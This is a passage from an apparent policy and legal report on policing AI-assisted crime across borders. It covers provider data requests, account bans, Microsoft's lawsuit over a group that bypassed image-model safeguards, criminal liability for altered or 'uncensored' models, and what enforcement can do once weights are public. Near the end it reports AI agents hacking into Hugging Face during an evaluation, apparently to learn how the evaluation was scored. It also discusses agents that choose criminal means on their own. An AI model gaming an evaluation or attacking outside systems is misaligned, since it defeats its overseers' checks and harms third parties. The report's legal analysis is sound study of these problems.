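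| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests.

Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half it received 22 requests for data, covering at most 63 accounts, and seven requests to preserve data. Even if Anthropic had banned all 63 accounts, they would be fewer than one in 20,000 of the accounts it banned in that period. Most bans probably don't concern anything the police would investigate. Police may also not know that a suspect used Claude unless they seize his computer or Anthropic tells them.

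AI providers report child sexual abuse material far more routinely. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Most of Anthropic's came from software that compares uploads with known images, which is much easier than recognising a new fraud. A similar clearing house for AI-assisted fraud would let a provider report a fraud ring without first working out which country's police to call.

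### Deciding when to call the police

Police say an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police. The case shows how hard it is for a company in one country to decide when to warn police in another, although it was not a cybercrime.

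OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account, and a human reviewer then considered whether to ban it and whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it did not see the credible and imminent planning it required for a referral. The suspect also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.

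OpenAI has since loosened its rules so that it can refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, method and time of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police. No one can know whether a report in June would have prevented the shooting. The second account is the more general warning, because a system designed to spot returning users missed one the company had already judged dangerous.

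### Microsoft's lawsuit

A provider can also sue. In December 2024 Microsoft filed a complaint against a group it calls Storm-2139, and the court kept the case secret until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) then named four alleged developers of the group's tools, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

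Microsoft says the group collected customers' login details left exposed online and used them to get into AI accounts. People then used the group's tools to bypass the safeguards and make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's amended complaint relied partly on American laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright protection.

The court issued an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, Microsoft said the seizure helped it investigate further and led some members to blame each other. Others published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. The company was also preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

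A lawsuit has practical advantages over a prosecution. Microsoft could take the website without waiting for MLA or persuading Iran to extradite anyone. But a civil court can't imprison the defendants, and someone in Iran can ignore its orders. The account of the group's panic comes from Microsoft, which wanted the suit to deter others. The seizure shows that a company can act quickly against equipment within a court's reach, but it doesn't show that the people behind the website stopped.

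### Are AI companies "service providers"?

The legal shortcuts for obtaining evidence apply only to certain kinds of company, and none of the main definitions mentions AI.

| Law | Companies it covers | Does a hosted AI service fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Services that let users communicate by computer, and companies that process or store data for those services or their users | Arguably |
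| CLOUD Act | Communications services, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing | Probably |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Communications services, domain and internet address services, and online services that let users contact each other or have data storage as a defining feature | Arguably for a chat app that saves conversations, less clearly for an API |

The American definition is the easiest to meet, because a company that runs a model for paying customers is processing their data. Anthropic tells governments they can ask it to keep data for 90 days under an American preservation rule, which applies to the same kinds of company as the CLOUD Act. This suggests Anthropic accepts that it is covered, though a court could disagree.

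Whether AI providers are covered is less clear in the EU. Chatbot users usually talk to a model and not to each other, so the answer depends largely on whether saved conversations are a defining feature of the service. A company could argue that people come for the answers and that the history is just a convenience. That argument is even stronger for an API that deletes requests soon after answering them. The Regulation clearly covers domain registrars, but it excludes financial services, so it doesn't help investigators get records from a bank.

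OpenAI and Anthropic already report under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's Irish company published the *Transparency Report 2025*, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) includes only the services the act covers. These reports show that the companies accept some EU regulation, but not whether a prosecutor can send them a ten-day order, because the two laws use different definitions.

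Under the Budapest Convention, an ordinary production order can require any person or company in a country to hand over data, whether or not it is a service provider. State D can therefore order its AI company to produce records after an MLA request. The definition of "service provider" matters mainly for the faster routes, such as asking a foreign company directly for account details under the Second Additional Protocol.

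Police who can't use a faster route may not be able to rely on companies to help voluntarily either. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2026) answers government requests only with valid legal process, unless it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury, an exception that doesn't cover a victim's lost savings.

Providers can delete records while lawyers are still arguing about definitions. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept API requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them. So the best evidence is likely to survive if the provider itself notices the crime.

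### The fraud ring with a hosted model

Suppose the AI company in state D is American and deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. On 1 March 2027, a messaging company tells it about accounts that keep sending the same investment pitch to strangers. The AI company searches for customers who produce that pitch and finds nine accounts that share a payment card or an internet address.

The provider should save the records before it bans the accounts, because a ban would alert the ring. On 1 March it can still save conversations going back to 30 January. If it waited until investigators in C identified the account on 8 March, all conversations from before 6 February would be gone.

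State C then asks for the records to be preserved. The American rule preserves them for 90 days, until 6 June, and one renewal extends this to 4 September. The average mutual legal assistance (MLA) request takes longer than that, so C has to submit its formal request well before the preservation expires.

Meanwhile the ring buys access through a reseller and starts again. The company may recognise the pitch and close the new accounts within days. The ban makes the fraud slower and more expensive but doesn't end it, because the ring still has its victims' phone numbers and its members can type the messages themselves.

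The saved conversations may be more useful than the ban. To collect money, the ring has to tell victims where to send it, so the conversations may contain bank account numbers or cryptocurrency addresses. If the AI company can lawfully pass these on, a bank can stop the transfers and a stablecoin issuer can freeze the coins. The AI company could also tell the messaging company which accounts to close. These steps would help some victims more than a trial years later.

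### Mistakes, surveillance and displacement

When a company closes an account, it investigates the case, decides it and hears any appeal itself. Sex workers have reported that payment companies closed their accounts and kept their money without warning or legal recourse, even when their work was legal. An AI provider can do similar harm by cutting off someone who depends on its model for work.

Anthropic lets banned users appeal. It overturned about 3 percent of the bans that users appealed in 2025 and 11 percent in the first half of 2026, when 42,000 people or businesses got their accounts back. Only 3.5 percent of banned users appealed in that period, so other mistaken bans probably went uncorrected. The rising success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. Either way, an independent body should be able to review at least the bans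 that take away people's livelihoods. Bans can take effect before the review, because delaying them would leave victims exposed.

Detection also means examining the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its system flags all of them along with one in every 10,000 of the rest. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, and only about 1 percent of those flagged will be dangerous. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations. After Tumbler Ridge, governments understandably want more referrals, which will also bring more innocent people to the attention of the police. A company can reasonably ban an account on weaker evidence than it needs to report someone, since a mistaken ban usually does less harm than a mistaken visit from armed officers.

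Bans may also push offenders towards open-weight models. OpenAI has already found users linked to malware campaigns asking ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese developer.

The vDOS case gives some idea of who would switch. Most customers who had paid by PayPal left instead of learning to use Bitcoin, but the operators adapted. Casual offenders are more like the customers, so a ban may make many of them give up. An organised ring is more like the operators and has good reason to set up its own model. The ring would still need to collect its victims' money, so banks and stablecoin issuers could act against it even after the AI company could no longer see its activity.

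## When is it a crime to make or share a model that others misuse?

Someone who loses his account with an AI company may switch to a model that another person has altered and published, or to a service that person sells. Under the cybercrime treaties, the supplier commits a crime only if he built or altered the tool mainly for hacking and intended people to use it that way. Publishing a general-purpose model doesn't meet this test, even if criminals later use it. The offence also doesn't cover tools for fraud or for making sexual images of children. Countries have to write their own laws against those tools, as Britain has started to do.

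### What the treaties forbid

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, on "misuse of devices", lets prosecutors act against people who supply hacking tools, even if no one has used the tools yet. The drafters wanted to stop a black market in such tools at its source, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the official commentary on the treaty.

The article applies to people who make, sell, import or distribute a tool, obtain it for use, or put it online for others. Compiling links to such tools can also count, even if the person doesn't host the files.

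The tool has to be a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for one of four crimes: breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data or disrupting a system. The supplier must act deliberately and "without right", and must specifically intend someone to use the tool for one of those crimes. Suspecting that a few customers will misuse it isn't enough. The treaty expressly exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of computers. Possessing a prohibited tool with the same intent is also an offence, though a country can limit this offence to people who have several.

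A defence that a model's weights are data and not a program would probably fail, because the article covers devices in general. According to the explanatory report, the drafters chose neutral language so that the offences would also apply to future technologies.

Article 11 of the UN Convention, whose final text is in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), applies the same test. It too covers only tools for hacking, interception and damage to data or systems.

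Article 6 also prohibits supplying passwords, access codes and similar data that let someone into a computer system. A state can opt out of much of the article, but it must still punish people who sell or distribute such data. This part fits the market for criminal AI well, because stolen accounts and API keys are among the most common goods sold there. A prosecutor must show that the seller intended buyers to commit a computer crime, but not what the model behind the account is for. Using a stolen account is normally a computer crime in itself, because it is illegal access.

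### Why the drafters protected dual-use tools

The drafters rejected two simpler rules. The first would have banned only tools made exclusively for crime. Prosecutors could rarely have proved this, because a seller can nearly always name some lawful use. The second would have covered every tool and relied on the supplier's intent alone, so the maker of an ordinary network scanner could have faced trial because prosecutors believed he meant it for crime.

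The word "primarily" was a compromise that, according to the explanatory report, should exclude most dual-use tools even before a court considers intent. Security staff need many of the same programs as criminals. For example, a company can run a password cracker on its own systems to find weak passwords before an attacker does. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view of the country's hacking-tool law in 2009, holding that a program's mere suitability for crime is not enough to bring it under the law.

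The case for protecting a general AI model is even stronger, because most of its users have nothing to do with computer security. But the compromise also protects some people who don't deserve it. Suppose a man gives a hacker an ordinary open-weight model, hoping the hacker will use it to attack a hospital. He has the criminal intent but hasn't supplied a prohibited tool, so prosecutors would have to charge him with aiding the attack, which normally means waiting until someone attempts it.

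### Four test cases

#### A general open-weight model

The developer of a general open-weight model does not commit an offence under article 6, because it trained the model to translate, answer questions and write software, and doesn't want anyone to break into computers. This holds even if tests show that the model can write working attack code, since liability depends on a tool's purpose, not its ability. A model trained specifically to find software flaws is closer to what the article prohibits, but a developer who makes it for authorised testing can rely on the exemption.

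#### A model fine-tuned to produce sexual images of children

This model has an obviously criminal purpose, but article 6 doesn't apply to it because that article covers only tools for the crimes in articles 2 to 5. Article 9 covers child abuse material.

Prosecutors can look for other crimes, such as possession. The person who fine-tuned the model has probably possessed abuse images if he trained it on them or tested the result. But states can opt out of the treaty's ban on possessing such images and its rule on artificial ones. Someone who has downloaded the model but not yet used it may have committed no crime under the treaty.

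A prosecutor might argue that the model file is itself illegal material, because the explanatory report counts stored data that a computer can convert into a picture as such material. This argument is weak for most models, which can produce pictures but don't store any particular one. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a model that reproduces its training images on request.

#### A wrapper service advertised for fraud

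Article 6 also leaves out tools for fraud, which article 8 covers as a separate offence. Some national laws fill this gap. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply any item, including a program or electronic data, intending that it be used for fraud. The item doesn't have to be designed for fraud, so an advertisement promising "undetectable" scam messages could be most of the evidence a prosecutor needs. In a country without such a law, prosecutors may have to show that the seller helped with a particular fraud or conspired with the people behind it. To do that they need to find a customer, which makes the service's records valuable.

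Many of these services also promise help with hacking, which makes article 6 relevant again. But customers may not get what was advertised, as with the Mistral-based service that lacked its promised hacking features. The advertisement is good evidence of what the seller wanted, but it is much more doubtful that he "adapted" anything primarily for hacking. His best defence might be that he never supplied the hacking features he advertised.

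#### A general model republished without its safeguards

Lawyers are most likely to disagree about models whose refusals have been removed. Removing them is certainly an adaptation, but the altered model answers everything the original refused, including questions from novelists, researchers and security staff. A publisher who writes only that the model no longer refuses is probably safe under article 6. One who also trains it on malware and advertises it with examples of working ransomware faces much more legal risk, because both the design and the intent then appear criminal.

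Some national laws are stricter. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply any article while "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a hacking offence or help with one, even if the supplier doesn't want this and the article wasn't designed for it. The law's reach depends on what "likely" means. If it is enough to believe that some user somewhere will probably commit such an offence, anyone who publishes a popular model is at risk, including the original developer. A court would probably look for a belief about a more specific group of users. On that reading, a publisher who posts the altered model on a hacking forum is much easier to convict than one who posts it on an ordinary model-sharing site.

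### Britain's offences for image tools

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two offences aimed at tools that make sexual images. One covers generators of child sexual abuse images, and the other "nudify" tools, which make fake intimate pictures of real people, typically from an ordinary photograph.

| | Article 6 of the Budapest Convention | Child abuse image generators (UK) | Nudify tools (UK) |
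|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Designed or adapted primarily for hacking or related crimes | Made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images | Made, adapted or supplied, in a reasonable person's view, for creating fake intimate images |
| Supplier's state of mind | Must want someone to use it for such a crime | Has a defence if he proves he didn't know, or have cause to suspect, what the tool was | No need to prove a criminal purpose |
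| Possession alone | A crime, with the same intent | A crime | Not covered |
| Maximum prison sentence | Set by each country | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | In force since 2004 | Still not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Both British offences apply to a "thing", which includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. This definition settles the argument about whether weights are covered, and it also covers a wrapper whose customers never receive a copy of the model.

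The offence on child abuse image generators clearly covers the fine-tuned model that article 6 misses, but probably not a general image model that someone could misuse in the same way. In May 2025 a minister described the plan as a ban on AI models "optimised" to produce such material, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The final wording, "made or adapted for use", is slightly looser, but a company that makes a general image model doesn't make it for that use. The government intends the offence to apply throughout the United Kingdom, according to its *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

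The rule on nudify tools depends on what a reasonable person would think, in all the circumstances, the tool was for, so a supplier can't escape liability by saying he meant it for art. The rule clearly covers an app that advertises with before-and-after pictures of women. Whether it covers a general image model that happens to undress people on request is less certain. It would matter how the company promoted the model and whether it knew what customers were doing.

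A supplier accused of this offence has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making such images without consent. The provider of a hosted model can point to filters, bans and human reviewers. The publisher of an open-weight model can filter the training data and train the model to refuse, but users can undo at least some of this work. The defence could require only that the publisher took every step open to him, or it could require him not to release a model he can't control afterwards. The first reading fits the wording better, although it is too generous to a publisher who makes only a token effort. The second would come close to banning some open-weight image models, which Parliament could have done openly if it wanted to.

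The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on the nudify offence on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence came into force.

#### Hosts, managers and testers

A website that stores models for its users doesn't commit either British offence if it didn't know that a file was a prohibited generator and removes it promptly after finding out. A charity that finds such a model can therefore put pressure on the site by reporting it. The site has no similar incentive to search for these models itself, because it has no duty to act until it knows about them.

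Managers can be guilty along with their company if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. The act also makes companies more widely responsible for crimes by senior managers, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks*. These rules matter most for a business that sells a nudify app and do little about a volunteer who uploads a model under a false name.

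Strict laws on illegal images can also stop honest developers from checking their own models. A developer may have to ask a model for child abuse images to find out whether it will produce them, and creating them is a crime. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson (2025), the British minister responsible for the bill, proposed a defence for people who test AI models for this material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence resembles article 6's exemption for security testing, and it seems essential if governments expect developers to remove these abilities before release.

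### Operation Cumberland and the missing laws

Most countries that have legislated on sexual deepfakes have focused on the images. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie (2026) compared several of these laws for Northern Ireland's legislature. In South Korea, creating a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three. Under a new Australian federal law, transmitting one carries up to six years. Where the law covers only the images, someone who builds the tool may be guilty only if they helped a particular user.

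After Operation Cumberland in February 2025, Europol complained that some countries lacked laws even on AI-generated child abuse images. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports that the images in that case were entirely artificial, so a law that protects only real children might not cover them. GZERO Media's *Europe's AI deepfake raid* could not establish the exact legal basis for the arrests.

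The missing laws hampered the operation but didn't stop it. Police identified 273 suspects and searched 33 homes, according to Good Morning America's *EU launches global sting operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Denmark could also prosecute such cases under its existing law. Court papers published by Anklagemyndigheden, the Danish prosecution service, show that a man in Randers faced charges in November 2024 over 36,209 fictitious images. Prosecutors said he had made them with AI programs on his own computer and sent them to several people. They charged him under the penal code's ordinary article on sexual material involving people under 18.

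The difficulty was therefore probably greatest when Danish police needed help from a country where the same pictures were legal, a problem that a new Danish law could not have solved.

### When only one country punishes the tool

Laws on tools will create similar problems, because fewer countries have them. Suppose the British offence on child abuse image generators is in force, and police in London identify a man abroad who fine-tuned such a model and supplied it to people in Britain. His country has adopted only the offences in the Budapest Convention. If it insists on dual criminality, it can refuse to extradite him for making the model, which isn't a crime there.

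The British request has a better chance if it describes everything he did. If he also shared sample images to promote the model, his country can treat him as a distributor of abuse material, provided it hasn't opted out of the rule on artificial images. Investigators should therefore look for other acts that both countries punish, for which the model can serve as evidence. This works less well against someone careful enough to publish only the weights.

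The length of the sentence can also affect whether police get help from abroad. Britain's offence on child abuse image generators carries five years, above the UN Convention's four-year threshold for help with crimes it doesn't list. The nudify offence carries only three, so police would have to connect the tool's maker to an offence the treaty does list, such as sharing intimate images without consent. Under the Budapest Convention, Britain can seek help with the nudify offence as it stands, although a member may still insist on dual criminality.

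Countries could avoid many of these problems by agreeing on a narrow offence for tools adapted to produce child abuse images. Such tools have hardly any lawful use outside testing and police work. A general offence of supplying "harmful" models would be much harder to agree on and probably undesirable. A government could use it against a developer whose model answers questions about a massacre the government denies.

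### Attacks that nobody intended

All the offences in the Budapest Convention require a person to act intentionally. This requirement is easy to apply if a hacker tells an AI agent to break into a bank, because the agent is his tool. It is harder to apply if he gives the agent a goal and the agent chooses a criminal way to reach it.

Suppose the fraud ring tells its agent to keep victims interested, and the agent breaks into a victim's email to learn more about her. The members are guilty of fraud in any case. Whether they are also guilty of hacking depends partly on the country, since the convention lets each country define "intentionally". In some legal systems, people intend a result if they foresee it as a real possibility and accept it, while other systems require more. The best evidence of the members' intent would be the instructions they gave the agent and what they did after earlier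 break-ins.

If an AI agent breaks into a computer system while carrying out a lawful task, it may be that no person has committed a crime. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

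A prosecutor in such a case can't put the agents on trial and may find no employee who wanted them to attack anyone. Charging the company doesn't solve the problem, because the convention's rules on corporate liability require a crime committed by a human. Article 6 doesn't help either, since a developer who tests a model's hacking skills doesn't want it to attack outsiders.

A country could make it a crime to run an agent recklessly, meaning despite a known, serious risk that it will attack other people's computers. That charge would be appropriate for a company that had already seen its agents escape and ran them again without better containment. Making ordinary carelessness a crime is harder to justify. It could send an engineer to prison for a mistake in a safety test and would give companies a strong reason to hide accidents that others could learn from. Civil claims and fines seem a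 better first response, because a court can make the company pay for the damage without proof that anyone intended it.

Civil claims are less convenient when the victim is in another country, because the victim may have to sue abroad. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is for criminal cases, so foreign police can't use it to get the company's logs if nobody has committed a crime. But investigators seldom know at the start whether a person ordered an attack, so they can open a hacking case and ask for the logs to be preserved. Those logs may show what the agent's operators told it to do.

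## What can still be enforced once a model's weights are public?

Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. Police and companies can still act against the services that sell access to it, the computers offenders rent, the money they collect and the offenders themselves. Two precedents from cybercrime are leaked attack code, which criminals have copied and altered for years, and Cobalt Strike, a lawful hacking tool that criminals pirated. The police did not get rid of the copies in either case. But they and their partners shut down most of the pirated Cobalt Strike servers they found, because those servers had to be reachable over the internet, which isn't necessary for a model on someone's own computer.

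### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall it, ban users, check usage logs or force an update. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model later, but that opening it is irreversible. Users can also remove the developer's built-in safeguards.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer force users to update. The developer can publish a corrected version, but lawful users may be slow to adopt it, and offenders have good reason to keep the old one.

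Hosted providers can also put a hidden watermark in the text or pictures their models produce. Someone who runs a model themselves can leave the watermark out or train the model to stop adding it, so a messaging company can't rely on watermarks to recognise a scammer's messages.

Published weights cross borders as easily as any other file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. It also warns that countries can't rely on prevention alone once the weights are public.

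### Mirai's descendants

Mirai is a program that tries common factory passwords to take over cameras, routers and other household devices, which it then uses for DDoS attacks. On 30 September 2016 its creators posted the source code on HackForums, where anyone could copy it. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traces what happened over the next five months.

Researchers collected 1,028 samples of Mirai and sorted its control servers into 33 clusters with separate infrastructure. They could not prove that each cluster had a different operator, but some operators were clearly rivals, since they used Mirai to attack each other's control servers. By mid-October newer clusters had overtaken the original botnet. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The researchers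 counted 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 targets.

The cluster that attacked Dyn was the most active of the 33, although its operators showed no sign of improving the code. Another cluster, whose operators kept adding new passwords, ranked only 19th. Evidently, a person with a copy of the code could do great harm without much skill. The study can't show how many attacks would have happened without the leak, because Mirai's creators were already attacking large targets before it.

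Courts later convicted Mirai's creators, but other people went on adapting their code. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes four later versions, run by different people, that exploit newer flaws. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) scanned two of Mirai's descendants for more than eight months and found that no single botnet was typical any longer. A defence that works against one descendant may therefore fail against another.

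The Mirai code is still in use after ten years. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the people behind the Aisuru botnet built it on the 2016 code. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* links Aisuru to an attack of 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025, about fifty times the size of the largest Mirai attack that Antonakakis and colleagues examined. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of Aisuru and three other botnets, which had infected more than three million devices. Around the same time, researchers found a new Mirai-based botnet competing for vulnerable devices, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*.

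### Babuk and LockBit's builder

In September 2021 a member of the Babuk ransomware group leaked its source code. Part of the code attacked ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine, so a single infection can stop much of a company's work. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten ransomware families that used the leaked code to attack ESXi. They began appearing in the second half of 2022, about a year after the leak, although researchers who mostly watched Windows may have missed earlier ones.

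Babuk's code may have helped experienced criminals too. Leaked chats show that the Conti group had trouble getting its own ESXi program to work in early 2021. A version that appeared in April 2022 resembles Babuk's code, but the two groups may have hired the same developer. SentinelOne found that groups with fewer resources were the least likely to change the code much.

LockBit's builder, a program that produces ransomware to the user's specifications, leaked in September 2022. The security company Kaspersky examined 396 LockBit samples for Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs*. Criminals had made 312 of them, or 79 percent, with leaked builders, according to The Hacker News' *LockBit 3.0 Ransomware Builder* (2023). The ransom notes in 77 samples didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders were using the group's tool. Many of the samples'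 settings were the builder's defaults.

These are counts of files, not victims, and one gang can produce many files. They still show that taking down the original group can leave a lot of its technology in circulation. Other criminals had the builder for 17 months before the police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024.

Defenders also benefited from the leaks. The Babuk code let researchers release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. Kaspersky's analysts used the LockBit builder to work out how each sample stored its settings, which the finished ransomware concealed.

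An open-weight model resembles this code in that copying it is free, punishing the author doesn't remove the copies, and people with little skill can use what others have made. The Babuk delay suggests that defenders may sometimes have months to prepare before criminals make full use of a release.

But malware has to run on the victim's device, where security companies can collect samples and learn to recognise it. The researchers used such samples to count the copies. A model stays on the offender's machine, and the victim sees only a message or a picture. Manufacturers can also fix the particular passwords or flaws that each Mirai variant depends on, but a software update can't stop people from believing a persuasive letter.

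### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a closer precedent because, unlike Mirai or ransomware, it has lawful users. Security staff use it to imitate attacks on their own company by installing a small program, called Beacon, that lets them control a computer from a server. Criminals have used pirated copies to control victims' computers since the mid-2010s. Microsoft links one pirated copy to the 2021 ransomware attack that forced offline Ireland's public health service, an organisation of more than 100,000 people. TechTarget reports that ransomware linked to pirated copies was used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

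In 2023 Fortra, which owns the security tool Cobalt Strike, went to court with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector. The court let them seize domains that criminals used with the tool, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). Microsoft had previously targeted the control servers of one malware family at a time. This time it wanted to remove pirated copies of Cobalt Strike wherever people hosted them, as it explains in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*.

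Police joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, which the National Crime Agency led. After more than two and a half years of preparation, they targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries in the last week of June 2024. Police took down some servers themselves, and they and their private partners notified providers about others. By the end of the week, 593 of the 690 instances (86 percent) were offline.

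Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use fell by 80 percent in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains, and the average time between finding a copy and taking it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of the gain in speed to automated detection and notices to hosting companies.

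The results are impressive, but they come from the company whose product criminals were using. Criminals may have hidden their servers better or switched to other tools. Ransomware groups also claimed many more victims in 2025, so fewer servers running pirated copies did not clearly mean fewer attacks.

Companies and police can pursue criminal copies of a dual-use tool without taking it away from lawful users, as they did with Cobalt Strike. Two features made this easier than it would be with an open-weight model. First, a pirated copy is unlawful whoever runs it, so a hosting company can remove it without investigating what the customer is doing. An open-weight model on a rented server is normally there with its developer's permission. Second, the pirated tool needs a server that Beacon, the program it installs on the victim's computer, can reach, and investigators can search the internet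 for such servers. Someone can run a model on a computer that accepts no outside connections.

A developer whose model licence forbids criminal use might be able to sue a service that breaks the licence, much as Fortra did. But Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload altered versions of a model. A ring that already ignores fraud law is also unlikely to respect copyright, so a licence claim is more useful for persuading a hosting company to act.

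### The fraud ring with a downloaded model

In the open-weight version of the fraud case, the ring in state A runs an altered model on rented servers in state B. The AI company in state D can't see what the ring does with the model, so investigators in state C, where the victims are, have to look elsewhere. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates.

| Point of control | What enforcement can do | Time the ring needs to recover | If the model runs on a home computer |
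|---|---|---|---|
| Site that distributes weights | Delete the file, obtain download records | None, if the ring has a copy | The download may still leave a record |
| Seller of modified versions | Arrest the seller, seize the customer list | Minutes, where free versions exist | The ring no longer needs the seller |
| Wrapper service | Seize servers and customer records | Hours or days | The ring doesn't need one |
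| Rented computers | Copy the disks, then switch off the machines | Hours or days | The ring doesn't need any |
| Payments | Close accounts, freeze coins | Days or weeks for a card-payment account | No escape |
| Offenders | Identify, charge and arrest them | Depends on who is arrested | Harder to find, but no legal protection |
| Victims' defences | Block messages, delay transfers, warn people | Until the ring finds a new method | No escape |

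#### Sites that distribute weights

Most people download open-weight models from large, legitimate sites. Tse and colleagues regard these sites, along with companies that run the models for others, as the main remaining places to control access after release. The sites also host altered versions of the models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories of models whose publishers had weakened or removed the safeguards, and it describes the number of such repositories as growing. Ordinary models complied with 19.2 percent of the study's unsafe requests on average, and the 20 altered models it tested complied much more often.

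Deleting a model from a hosting site doesn't stop a fraud ring that already has a copy, but the site's download records may help investigators. A list of everyone who downloaded a popular model is almost useless to them, because such a model can have millions of downloads a month. If the ring used an altered version that only 400 people had downloaded, the list might include an address that also appears in the fraud case. This works only if the site still has the records, and the ring may have downloaded the model long before anyone reported the fraud.

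Sites that host model weights could also check users' identities before a download. This would deter some casual offenders, but one verified user can post a copy elsewhere. Checks on every model would burden students and researchers for very little gain. Sites have a better case for removing versions whose publishers advertise them for crime.

#### Sellers and wrapper services

The ring in this case altered the model on its own. If it had bought an altered version, investigators could have identified the ring from the seller's payment and message records. To convict the seller, prosecutors would have to meet the legal tests for supplying criminal tools, and free versions make any one seller easy to replace.

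Wrapper services are easier targets because they advertise. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot for criminals that appears in Google's search results and has five subscription levels and a cryptocurrency checkout. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it had no model of its own and rented access to other companies' models, with its main abilities tied to Grok. Closing the operator's account could stop a service like Kriminal.ai, but not one that runs an open-weight model itself. CyberScoop's *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral, xAI Grok* reports that researchers traced some products sold as "WormGPT" to Grok and others to a Mistral model. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, the sellers of Nytheon AI built it from several lawful open models. Police would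 have to seize the servers to stop a service like this. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* warns that criminals are starting to run their own AI infrastructure, similar to the "bulletproof" hosting companies that ignore complaints.

Investigators can't always tell whether a product uses a local model or someone else's service. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix could not determine this for one product, DarkGPT. Test purchases can help, as they did with the booters, but a chatbot's answers about which model it runs are poor evidence.

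Red Hot Cyber reports that the original WormGPT appeared in June 2023 and closed after the journalist Brian Krebs investigated it, and that imitators soon spread on underground forums. The seller may still have lost customers because of the closure, as the booter services did after the police seizures.

#### Rented computers

The servers in B are the best source of evidence in this version of the case, because they may hold the altered model, its instructions, the list of targets and the conversations. No AI company can supply their address, so C first has to find them another way, for example through the fake trading site. Two MLA requests, one to identify the host and one to obtain the data, would again take about twenty months.

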